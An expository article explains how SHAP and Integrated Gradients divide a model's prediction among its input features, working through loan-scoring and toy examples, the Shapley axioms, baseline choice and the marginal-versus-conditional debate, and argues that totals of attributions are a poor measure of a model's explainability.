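# SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the use of attribution totals to measure explainability

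## What a feature attribution is and what an explainability score claims

Feature attribution is a way to explain a single output of a machine learning model, such as one loan applicant's credit score. It divides the output among the model's inputs, giving each a number for its share. Two of the most widely used methods are SHAP and Integrated Gradients. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

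SHAP and Integrated Gradients both return a list of numbers called attributions. Some researchers reduce this list to a single number, such as the total size of the attributions or a measure of how evenly they spread over the features, and treat it as a score for how explainable the model is. This can fail even when the attributions are correct, because they only relate features to one output, while an explainability score is meant to describe a whole model and how well people can understand it.

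### Models, features and outputs

Here, a model is a function that takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number. Each input is called a feature, such as a patient's age, the brightness of one pixel, or a word in a sentence.

When a model sorts inputs into two classes, say "will repay" and "will default", the number it returns is usually a probability. Behind the probability there is usually a raw score, the logit, which can take any value from minus to plus infinity. The logistic function turns the logit z into the probability p:

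p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), or the other way round, z = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A raw score, or logit, of 0 means a probability of 50%, a logit of 2 about 88% and a logit of 4 about 98%. So the first two points of raw score add about 38 percentage points, and the next two add only about 10.

An attribution method can divide up either the raw score or the probability, and the choice can change which feature ranks highest. *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, a page of the SHAP documentation, shows this with a made-up model that adds 1 to the raw score (the logit) if feature A is above 0, and adds 100 if feature B is above 1.5, which is rare. For an input where neither condition holds, the attributions on the raw score are about −0.5 for A and −6 for B. B's is larger because the input misses the rare jump of 100. For the same model and input, the attributions on the probability are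 −0.11 for A and −0.03 for B, because a jump of 100 in the raw score can't push a probability past 1.

A user of the SHAP software, asstergi (2018), opened a GitHub issue because the output value in a yes/no classification task lay outside the range from 0 to 1. The reply was that for XGBoost, a popular kind of model built from decision trees, the software explains the log-odds, another name for the logit. Anyone who compares attribution totals between two models has to check first that both sets of attributions are in the same units.

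A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as a patient's diagnosis, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) divides global explanations into those that measure how much a feature makes the predictions vary and those that measure how much it improves their accuracy. If the model has fitted noise, a feature can make the predictions vary a lot but improve their accuracy very little. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are primarily local methods, but people commonly average the absolute values of their attributions over many inputs to produce a global summary.

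### An attribution for one loan applicant

Suppose a lender computes a raw score for repayment from three features, with income and debt in thousands of dollars:

score = −2 + 0.04 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.20 × years in current job

An applicant earns 80, owes 20 and has been in her job for 2 years. Her score is −0.4, which corresponds to a repayment probability of about 40%. The average applicant earns 50, owes 10 and has been in their job for 5 years, which gives a score of 0 and a probability of 50%.

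Each feature's contribution to her below-average score is its weight times the difference between her value and the average value. Her income contributes 0.04 × 30 = +1.2, her debt −0.10 × 10 = −1.0, and her short time in the job 0.20 × (−3) = −0.6. The attribution vector is (+1.2, −1.0, −0.6). Its entries add up to −0.4, the gap between her score and the average applicant's. This property is called completeness. Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP reduces to this rule for a linear model whose features are independent. Integrated Gradients gives the same three numbers if the average applicant is the reference, because the gradient of a linear model equals its weights everywhere. The two methods start to differ when the model is not linear.

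### Why every attribution needs a reference

The calculation above used the average applicant as its point of comparison, and some such comparison is unavoidable. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a vector of contributions relative to a chosen baseline input. They reason that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. For a network that recognises objects in photographs, they suggest an all-black image as the baseline.

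Most models can't run with a feature missing. The lender's formula, for example, needs all three numbers. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) reviews 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, and they handle the removal in many different ways. Some methods put in zeros or a default value such as grey pixels. Others blur part of the image, draw replacement values from a dataset or a generative model, or train a separate model for each subset of the features.

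The stand-in has a large effect on the result. Here is the same applicant, with the same score of −0.4, against three different references:

| Reference (income, debt, years) | Score of the reference | Income | Debt | Years in job | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (50, 10, 5) | 0 | +1.2 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Typical approved applicant (80, 5, 8) | +2.3 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −2.7 |
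| All zeros (0, 0, 0) | −2.0 | +3.2 | −2.0 | +0.4 | +1.6 |

Her income is the biggest factor in the top row and irrelevant in the middle one. Her two years in the job count against her in the first two rows and in her favour in the last. Each row is calculated correctly for the comparison it makes. If she wants to know why other people got the loan and she didn't, she probably needs the middle row. The row of zeros is the hardest to defend here, because an income of zero describes a destitute applicant, not one whose income is unknown, and a debt of zero describes an unusually unburdened one.

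A single reference input of this kind is called a baseline. A method can instead use a background distribution, drawing many values for the absent feature, typically from past applicants, and averaging the model's outputs over them. For a linear formula, the two approaches give the same result if the baseline is the average applicant, but in general they differ. Suppose the lender adds a bonus of 1 point for incomes above 100, and one applicant in ten qualifies. The average applicant earns 50 and gets no bonus, so the baseline output includes no bonus, while the average output over the background distribution includes 0.1 points of it.

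Using a background distribution also requires choosing whether to draw values for an absent feature from all past applicants or only from those who resemble this applicant in the remaining features. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that drawing from all applicants breaks the dependencies between features, so the model has to produce outputs for combinations that rarely occur in the data, such as a tiny income with an enormous mortgage. Drawing from similar applicants avoids this, but a feature can then receive credit for the effects of other features correlated with it.

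### Importance, explanation complexity and explainability

An attribution vector can be summarised in one number, which could measure any of at least three things.

Each entry of the attribution vector describes a feature's importance, meaning how much the feature moves the output. Importance depends on the model and the reference used.

Another is explanation complexity, or how much a reader has to take in from one explanation. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) treats an explanation as complex if it spreads the credit over all the features and simple if one feature gets all of it, and measures the spread with entropy. The paper separates complexity from faithfulness, which is whether the attributions match what the model does when its inputs change. In its account, an explanation can be faithful and still too complex for its reader.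 Complexity metrics assume, according to *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024), that people get more out of sparser attributions because these take less mental effort.

The explainability of the model itself is how far people can understand and predict it with the explanations available to them. Nvidia's *Explainable AI for credit risk management*, a case study on the UK government's website, takes its definition from the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Under that definition, explainability depends on whether the people affected by an outcome can understand how the system arrived at it. ISO (2025), the international standards body, also organises its technical specification on explainability around the objectives of stakeholders, from academics to end users.

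*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) argues that interpretability, its word for much the same idea as explainability, is a latent property that nobody can measure directly. Designers can change things that may influence it, like the number of features or whether the user sees the model's internals. Researchers can then measure whether people predict the model's output, follow it when it is right and catch its mistakes. The paper adds that a regulator asking why one person was denied a loan and a data scientist looking for a bug may need quite different things from an explanation. If so, even a good measure of explainability might not produce a single number for each model.

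The loan example shows that the three are different. If the lender doubles every number in the formula, the applicant's attributions also double, to +2.4, −2.0 and −1.2, so every feature is twice as important to the raw score. Each feature's share of the total size stays the same (43%, 36% and 21%), so the explanation is no more complex. The new formula is also no harder to understand than the old one.

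Under the original formula, an applicant who also earns 80 but has average debt and average time in the job has the attribution vector (+1.2, 0, 0) against the average applicant. This explanation is simpler than the first applicant's, with one nonzero entry instead of three. Both explanations come from the same model, so the difference between them can't be a difference in the model's explainability.

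Finally, a model can have simpler explanations and still be much harder to understand. Suppose a rival lender looks only at income and uses a long, patternless table of scores, such as 0 at an income of 50, +1.2 at 80, −0.9 at 81 and +0.3 at 82. With the average applicant as the baseline, every explanation of this model has at most one nonzero entry, so on explanation complexity the table does at least as well as the three-feature formula for every applicant, and usually better. But someone who has read a hundred of these explanations still can't predict the score for an income they haven't seen. With the original formula, someone who knows it is linear can recover all three weights from the first applicant's explanation alone, and can then predict every score the lender will give.

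### Why people want a single score

A single explainability score appeals to a bank that wants to know which of two similarly accurate credit models is more explainable, and to an auditor who wants a threshold to check. Attribution methods produce a separate vector for each prediction, so somebody has to summarise these vectors before they can serve either purpose.

Public collections of metrics reflect this demand. Anyone can submit a metric to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and the OECD also adds metrics automatically from research papers, using ChatGPT for some of the classification. The catalogue lists SHAP as a metric, which is a bit odd, since SHAP produces a number for every feature of every prediction and no grade for the model. Another entry, which does produce a grade, is meant to capture "the degree of explainability with a single measure", on the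 stated assumption that a model is more explainable when its feature importances have lower entropy. A listing is weak evidence that a metric works. The OECD says its Secretariat vets submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but it also states in a disclaimer that it neither vets nor endorses the tools and metrics themselves.

### Two toy models

We can work out attributions and scores by hand using two models much smaller than the loan formula. Each takes three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, which are 1 for yes and 0 for no.

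The average model returns (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) / 3. The parity model returns 1 if an odd number of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. For both, the output depends only on how many inputs are 1:

| Number of inputs equal to 1 | Average | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

In the average model, switching an input from 0 to 1 adds 1/3 to the output, whatever the other inputs are. In the parity model, the same switch adds 1 or subtracts 1, depending on the other two inputs. This kind of dependence is called an interaction, and it means the output can't be written as a sum of each feature's separate effect.

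## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

If we switch the three inputs of the parity model from 0 to 1 one at a time, the output goes up by 1, down by 1 and up by 1. The −1 goes to whichever input we switch second. The same problem comes up in any model with interactions, so a method that gives each feature one number needs a rule for combining its different effects. SHAP averages each feature's effects over every possible order.

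### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 as a way to share the payoff of a joint effort among the players who produced it. A game, in his sense, is a set of n players together with a value function v, which gives the payoff v(S) for every group S that might form. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. An employee's marginal contribution to a group is the profit with her minus the profit without her. Her Shapley value is a weighted average of her marginal contributions to all the groups she could join:

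φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all groups S that don't contain i.

Here |S| is the number of players in S, and n! is the number of orders in which n players can arrive. The weight is the fraction of those orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before player i. So φᵢ is the average, over all the orders, of what player i adds on arrival.

To use this on a model, we treat the features as players and let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S have their actual values and the others vary. Take the model f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂, where the two inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 the output is 3, and the value function is:

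| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| x₁ | 2 |
| x₂ | 1.5 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 3 |

If x₁ is added first, it contributes 1, and x₂ then contributes another 1. If x₂ is added first, it contributes 0.5, and x₁ then contributes 1.5. The averages are 1.25 for x₁ and 0.75 for x₂, which add up to 2, the difference between the output of 3 and the average output of 1.

### What the axioms prove

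The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other division has all of these properties:

- Completeness, or efficiency in game theory: the shares add up to the payoff of the full group minus the payoff of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player, or dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a game's payoffs are the sums of the payoffs in two other games, each player's share is the sum of their shares in those two.

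Shapley needed only three axioms. As given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, his efficiency axiom requires that if a group's members alone determine the payoff, they share all of it. This leaves nothing for the null players, so they don't need a separate axiom.

The uniqueness proof splits a game into simple pieces in which the axioms determine every share. Each piece has a fixed value if a particular group of features is complete, and zero otherwise. Measured from the starting value of 1, the game above has three pieces: 1 for knowing x₁, 0.5 for knowing x₂, and another 0.5 for knowing both. Within a piece, features outside the group get nothing because they are null players. Members get equal shares by symmetry, and by completeness those shares add up to the piece's full value. Additivity then requires us to add up each feature's shares across the pieces, so x₁ gets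 1 + 0.25 and x₂ gets 0.5 + 0.25.

The proof also makes it clear what the Shapley value does with an interaction, which is to split it equally among the features involved.

The Shapley value's uniqueness theorem applies even when the user has only one model to explain, although the additivity axiom compares a game with other games. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms need only apply to the games built by adding and subtracting the subgames of a single game.

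Additivity may not be a reasonable requirement. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, meaning symmetry and null player. Without additivity, we could give every feature that isn't a null player the same share, which would be useless for a linear model. Kumar and colleagues show that the Shapley value does exactly this when the model multiplies independent features that each average zero. If x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.5, the product is 5 and each feature gets 2.5, and any other pair of values would also be split equally. This is a fair complaint if the scores are supposed to show which feature to change. But in this case neither feature changes the average output on its own, so it's hard to say what a better division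 would be.

The theorem also takes the value function as given. Suppose we replace absent features with zeros instead of averaging over their possible values. For the same model and input, v is then 0 for no features, 1 for x₁ alone, 0 for x₂ alone and 3 for both, so the Shapley values are 2 and 1 instead of 1.25 and 0.75. Each pair is the only division that satisfies the axioms for its value function, but the axioms don't determine which value function to use.

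### Lundberg and Lee's construction

Lundberg and Lee arrived at the Shapley value by starting from the form of the explanation. They treated an explanation as a small model in its own right:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Each zᵢ is 1 if feature i is known and 0 if it is absent, and φ₀ is the output with no features known. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that six existing methods already produced explanations of this form. One of them was LIME, which perturbs an input, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them. They proposed three properties to settle which numbers φᵢ to use.

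Local accuracy is the SHAP paper's name for completeness. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input being explained gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, that feature's score must not fall. By the paper's theorem, only the Shapley values have all three properties, so methods such as LIME, which chose its weights by rule of thumb, must violate local accuracy or consistency in some cases.

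The consistency property goes back to *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982), which proved that the Shapley value is the only division that is efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic. Strong monotonicity is essentially consistency. Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out because they considered it redundant in their setting. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this was a mistake, and they give a counterexample. Suppose a model computes the product x₁x₂x₃, where each input is almost always 0, and we want to explain its output when all three are 1. A rule that uses only the order x₁, x₂, x₃, instead of averaging over all orders, has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties, yet it gives practically the whole output to x₃. Adding symmetry back to the list fixes the mistake and doesn't change the scores that anybody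 computes.

Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP's scores with people's intuitions. In one task, 30 people divided a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. In another, 52 people divided prize money among three men whose winnings depended on the best score any of them got. The answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. This is decent evidence that the Shapley value matches how people share out credit in small games they fully understand. In the sickness example, each symptom gets +1 when a patient has both, although adding either symptom to the other lowers the score by 3.

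### Three ways to fill in an absent feature

Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the known features. This is hard to compute, so they proposed two simplifications. If the features are independent, one can draw the absent ones from the whole dataset and ignore the known ones. If the model is also linear, one can just plug in the averages. These amount to different value functions, and people now use all of them deliberately:

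| Value function | What fills in for absent features | Scores for x₁ + 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | one fixed input, here (0, 0) | 2 and 1 |
| Marginal ("interventional") | draws from the background distribution, ignoring the known features | 1.25 and 0.75 |
| Conditional ("observational") | draws from the background distribution, given the known features | 1.25 and 0.75 |

Replacing missing features with baseline values is the simplest method to compute and probably the easiest to get wrong. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a linear model that takes height, weight and gender, with an all-zero baseline. Being male gets a score of 0 if the dataset codes men as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model if it codes men as 1.

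A feature's marginal score is the average of its scores over many baselines. The example has four equally likely baselines. The scores for x₁ are 2, 3, 0 and 0, which average 1.25, and the scores for x₂ are 1, 0, 2 and 0, which average 0.75.

The marginal and conditional scores agree here because the two inputs are independent, and they come apart when features are correlated. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the plainest possible example. The model is f = x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ that the model ignores. Both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the average output is 0.5. At (1, 1), the two value functions are:

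| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the row for x₂. The marginal version averages over x₁ without regard to x₂, so the expected output stays at 0.5. The conditional version takes into account that x₁ = 1 whenever x₂ = 1, so the expected output rises to 1. The marginal scores are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The conditional scores are 0.25 each, so x₂ gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

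This does not violate the null-player axiom, because the axiom applies to the game v, not the model f, and x₂ adds information in the conditional game. Both sets of scores total 0.5, but one assigns it all to a single feature and the other splits it evenly. A measure of how concentrated an explanation is will therefore give very different results for the same model and input.

### The dispute over correlated features

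Sundararajan and Najmi argue that there are so many ways to explain models with Shapley values that the uniqueness theorem no longer supports any of them. Most of their examples are about the conditional version. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional scores for the other seven were not zero. An auditor who had asked for a model that ignores sex could wrongly conclude from such scores that the model uses it.

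They also found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten features' scores identical. With noise, no two patients have the exact same value for any feature, so whichever feature becomes known first identifies the patient and gets all the credit. Each feature comes first equally often, so the scores are equal. This happens because the method conditions on exact matches in a finite dataset. Averaging over similar patients helps, but it leaves open how similar they should be.

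Another of their examples doesn't depend on scarce data. The model is f = 100x + y, and the only combinations of x and y that occur are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all equally common. Going from (1, 1) to (1, 0) lowers the output by 1 but raises the conditional score of y from about −8 to about +16, because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1 and so implies a high output.

They propose using a fixed baseline instead. They prove that this version is the only method that satisfies a set of axioms applied directly to the model f, including a null-player axiom and one that makes the scores independent of a feature's units. This closes the gap between the axioms and the model, but someone still has to choose the baseline.

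Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version on causal grounds. They argue that an explanation of a program should describe what its inputs do to its output, so it should use the effect of setting an input rather than the effect of observing it. For example, a lender can infer something about an applicant's income from her large mortgage, but typing a larger number into the mortgage field of the lender's software doesn't change the income field. The marginal expectation gives the effect of setting some of a program's inputs, however mortgages and incomes are causally related in the outside world. On this view, the marginal expectation was the right quantity, though Lundberg and Lee had offered it as an approximation, and attempts to improve it by estimating conditional expectations made it worse.

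Kumar and colleagues think neither version works in general. The marginal version runs the model on inputs that can't exist. Suppose a dataset contains x₁, x₂ and a third column that is always their product. Computing marginal scores requires running the model on combinations where the third column isn't the product of the other two. No such inputs appear in the training data, so the model's outputs for them are more or less arbitrary, but they still go into the scores. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues that exploits this using models that discriminate when run on real people's data but not when run on the artificial inputs.

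They object to the conditional version because its scores depend on which features one chooses to list. For example, suppose we add a column x₃ to f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ that is an exact copy of x₂. The conditional scores change from 1.25 for x₁ and 0.75 for x₂ to 1.33 for x₁ and 0.33 each for x₂ and its copy. The outputs are the same on every real input, yet the score of x₁ rises, and x₂ and its copy together score less than x₂ did alone. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore disagree just because one included a redundant column.

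Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the two versions explain different things. Marginal scores are true to the model because they give credit only to features it uses, while conditional scores are true to the data because they reflect its correlations. They test each version on a task meant to suit it.

For the marginal version, the task was to help loan applicants. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They then ranked each applicant's features by their scores and changed up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But this result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model like this one, setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly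 the feature's marginal score.

The conditional version was tested on finding the genes that affect a drug response. The data were real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, and a simulated response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, a kind of linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, because conditional scores also gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. Credit could also be spread by training an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, and using marginal scores on that. The experiment shows that spreading credit helps in a search for causes, and that this can be done through the choice of model as well as the value function.

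Giving credit to features a model doesn't use is sometimes useful. The same paper describes a model trained to predict whether people in a US health survey would die within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Conditional scores still gave body mass index some importance because it correlates with the other features. If the omitted feature were race, a regulator might well want to know that the model used features correlated with it.

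The marginal version seems better to me than the conditional one for explaining what a particular model computes, but it still evaluates the model on impossible inputs.

The conditional version measures how much information features carry about the model's output, which is a legitimate use as long as the result isn't read as a list of what the model uses. Chen, Covert and colleagues likewise recommend keeping both versions, this one for studying information in the data and the other for studying what the model uses. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses the distinction between "true to the model" and "true to the data", and compares both versions on four prediction tasks from US census data.

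*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another option, which uses knowledge of how the features cause one another. If education raises income and income raises a credit score, education gets credit for its total effect, which the method can separate into direct and indirect parts. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that this requires a diagram of which features cause which, and that nobody has one in the vast majority of applications.

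### KernelSHAP

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even an exactly computed SHAP score can be zero for a feature that is relevant to the prediction. For most models, exact computation is also infeasible. The formula requires v(S) for every set of features, and n features have 2ⁿ sets, which is 1,024 for 10 features and more than a billion for 30. With a background distribution, each set also takes many runs of the model, one for every draw. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth for all games.

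The obvious shortcut is to sample some of the orders at random and average over those. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead treats the problem as a regression. It looks for the scores that make the additive explanation g fit the value function as closely as possible, by minimising

Σ π(S) × [ v(S) − φ₀ − (sum of φᵢ for the features i in S) ]²

over the sets S, with the weights, or kernel,

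π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With these weights, and with all the sets included, the solution is exactly the Shapley values.

The kernel is infinite for the empty set and the full set because its formula divides by zero, so g must match v exactly for those two sets. This guarantees completeness. In the example f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂, it fixes φ₀ at 1 and the sum of the two scores at 2. Matching v exactly for the remaining sets, {x₁} and {x₂}, would give φ₁ = 1 and φ₂ = 0.5, which add up to only 1.5. Both sets have the same weight, so the best fit splits the missing 0.5 equally, and the scores are again 1.25 and 0.75.

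With more features, the kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large sets. For 10 features, a set of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a set of five has a weight of about 0.0014. Very small and very large sets show a feature's effect when almost none or almost all of the other features are present.

Drawing a moderate number of sets according to these weights and fitting the regression only to them reduces the computation. It also introduces random error, so two runs on the same prediction can give different scores. According to Chen, Covert and colleagues, the estimates approach the true values as the number of sets grows, and they show little systematic bias even with a moderate number. Lundberg and Lee also describe a version that penalises nonzero scores, which reduces the random error but introduces some bias.

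Chen, Covert and colleagues compared several sampling methods on tree models for which they could compute exact SHAP values. A form of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled set of features with its complement converged fastest with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, other methods did better, apparently because they could use fewer samples on features that hardly matter.

KernelSHAP forces its scores to add up to the correct total however few feature sets it samples, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate despite random sampling error.

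The other source of error is the value function. Kumar and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations, while KernelSHAP estimates them by drawing absent features from the marginal distribution. A user who wants conditional scores from correlated data can't get them by sampling more, because the estimates converge to the marginal scores. Even a user who wants marginal scores will get results that depend on which background examples they supply.

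### TreeSHAP and Deep SHAP

For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP avoids exponential running time and random sampling. A decision tree sends an input left or right at a series of splits until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe two algorithms called TreeSHAP that compute different things.

Interventional TreeSHAP computes baseline and marginal scores exactly. It treats each leaf as a separate game whose only players are the features on the path to that leaf. For example, the model f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ is a tree with three leaves when its inputs are 0 or 1. The output is 0 if x₁ = 0, 1 if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and 3 if both are 1. Suppose we explain the prediction at (1, 1) against the baseline (0, 0).

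An input reaches the leaf with output 3 only when both features are present, so each gets half, or 1.5. It reaches the leaf with output 1 only when x₁ is present and x₂ is absent. If x₁ is added first, it raises this leaf's contribution by 1, and adding x₂ then lowers it by 1. If x₂ is added first, the input never reaches this leaf, so neither feature gets any credit. Averaging the two orders gives +0.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. The leaf with output 0 contributes nothing, so the totals are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, the same as before.

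Additivity lets the algorithm sum over the leaves like this, and then over all the trees in a larger model. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the trees and the number of baselines, rather than doubling with each extra feature. The scores are exact for the baselines supplied, but they are still marginal scores, so they still depend on the model's outputs for impossible inputs.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP estimates conditional scores without background data. When it reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. This is fast and gives the same answer every time, but the estimate is biased. The counts at a split include only the examples that reached it, so they reflect some correlations between features and miss others.

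The copied feature shows how large the bias can be. If a tree for f = x₁ splits only on x₁, knowing x₂ doesn't change which branches the algorithm follows. Path-dependent TreeSHAP therefore gives x₂ a score of 0, although its true conditional score is 0.25. As Kumar and colleagues explain, the trees contain no information about features they don't use. Sundararajan and Najmi found the method's assumptions unclear and emailed Lundberg, who told them it implicitly assumes "the distribution generated by the tree".

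Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP for neural networks, which have no leaves to sum over. It computes Shapley values for small components of the network and passes them backwards from layer to layer. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the result depends on how the network is wired as well as on the function it computes. Their analogy is the product x₁x₂x₃, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros. If a program multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, the layered method assigns 1/4 to each of them and 1/2 to x₃. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, x₁ gets the 1/2. The Shapley value of the whole function is 1/3 for each input in both cases.

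## How Integrated Gradients divides a prediction among features

Gradients avoid Deep SHAP's dependence on how a network is wired. The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes, so it depends only on the function the network computes. For the linear loan formula, multiplying each gradient by the feature's difference from the baseline gives the applicant's attributions. The same calculation is easy to apply to a neural network, since the software that trains it already computes gradients.

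This goes wrong when the output has levelled off, a condition known as saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues show it with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. So f rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the gradient times the input is also 0, even though x is the only input and the output is 1 higher than at the baseline of x = 0.

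### The formula

Integrated Gradients uses the gradients along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature i on that line. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1.

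Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let h(α) be the model's output at the point α of the way along the line. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

h′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ, summed over all features i.

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the attributions, which therefore equals F(x) − F(x′). The gradient must exist at almost every point on the line. It usually does, even if the function has kinks, because a line normally crosses a kink at a single point.

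The same argument works for any path from the baseline to the input if we replace xᵢ − x′ᵢ with each feature's rate of change along the path. This general result is the fundamental theorem for line integrals. Every path therefore defines an attribution method that satisfies completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call these path methods.

Completeness lets researchers add up attributions in groups. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one prediction's score and all other pairs contributed −3%. In a related network, several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. This led the researchers to discover a flaw in the architecture: the network didn't fully combine the information about atoms with the information about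 pairs.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method by completeness and these further properties:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. A second part adds that a feature the function doesn't depend on gets zero, which is the null-player axiom applied to the model itself.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently their designers built them.
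- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have the same value and the same baseline value, they get the same attribution.

Plain gradients violate sensitivity, as the saturated network shows. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, another method for neural networks, avoid the saturation problem by comparing the input with a baseline, but they violate implementation invariance. They replace gradients with finite differences and combine these layer by layer, although the chain rule doesn't generally hold for such differences. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that compute the same function and found that each method gave the two networks different attributions.

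### Cost sharing and the uniqueness claim

Suppose the cost of a project depends on how much each participant demands. The Aumann–Shapley method, published in 1974, scales all the demands up together from zero and averages each participant's marginal cost along the way. It then charges each participant that average times their demand. For example, if the cost is the cube of the total demand and two participants demand 1 and 2 units, the total cost is 27 and they pay 9 and 18, or 9 per unit. Integrated Gradients is the same method with features in place of demands and the baseline in place of zero.

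Sundararajan and colleagues drew on this literature to argue that Integrated Gradients is unique. They cited a theorem by Eric Friedman as proof that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the second part of sensitivity. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Later work found gaps in both steps of this argument.

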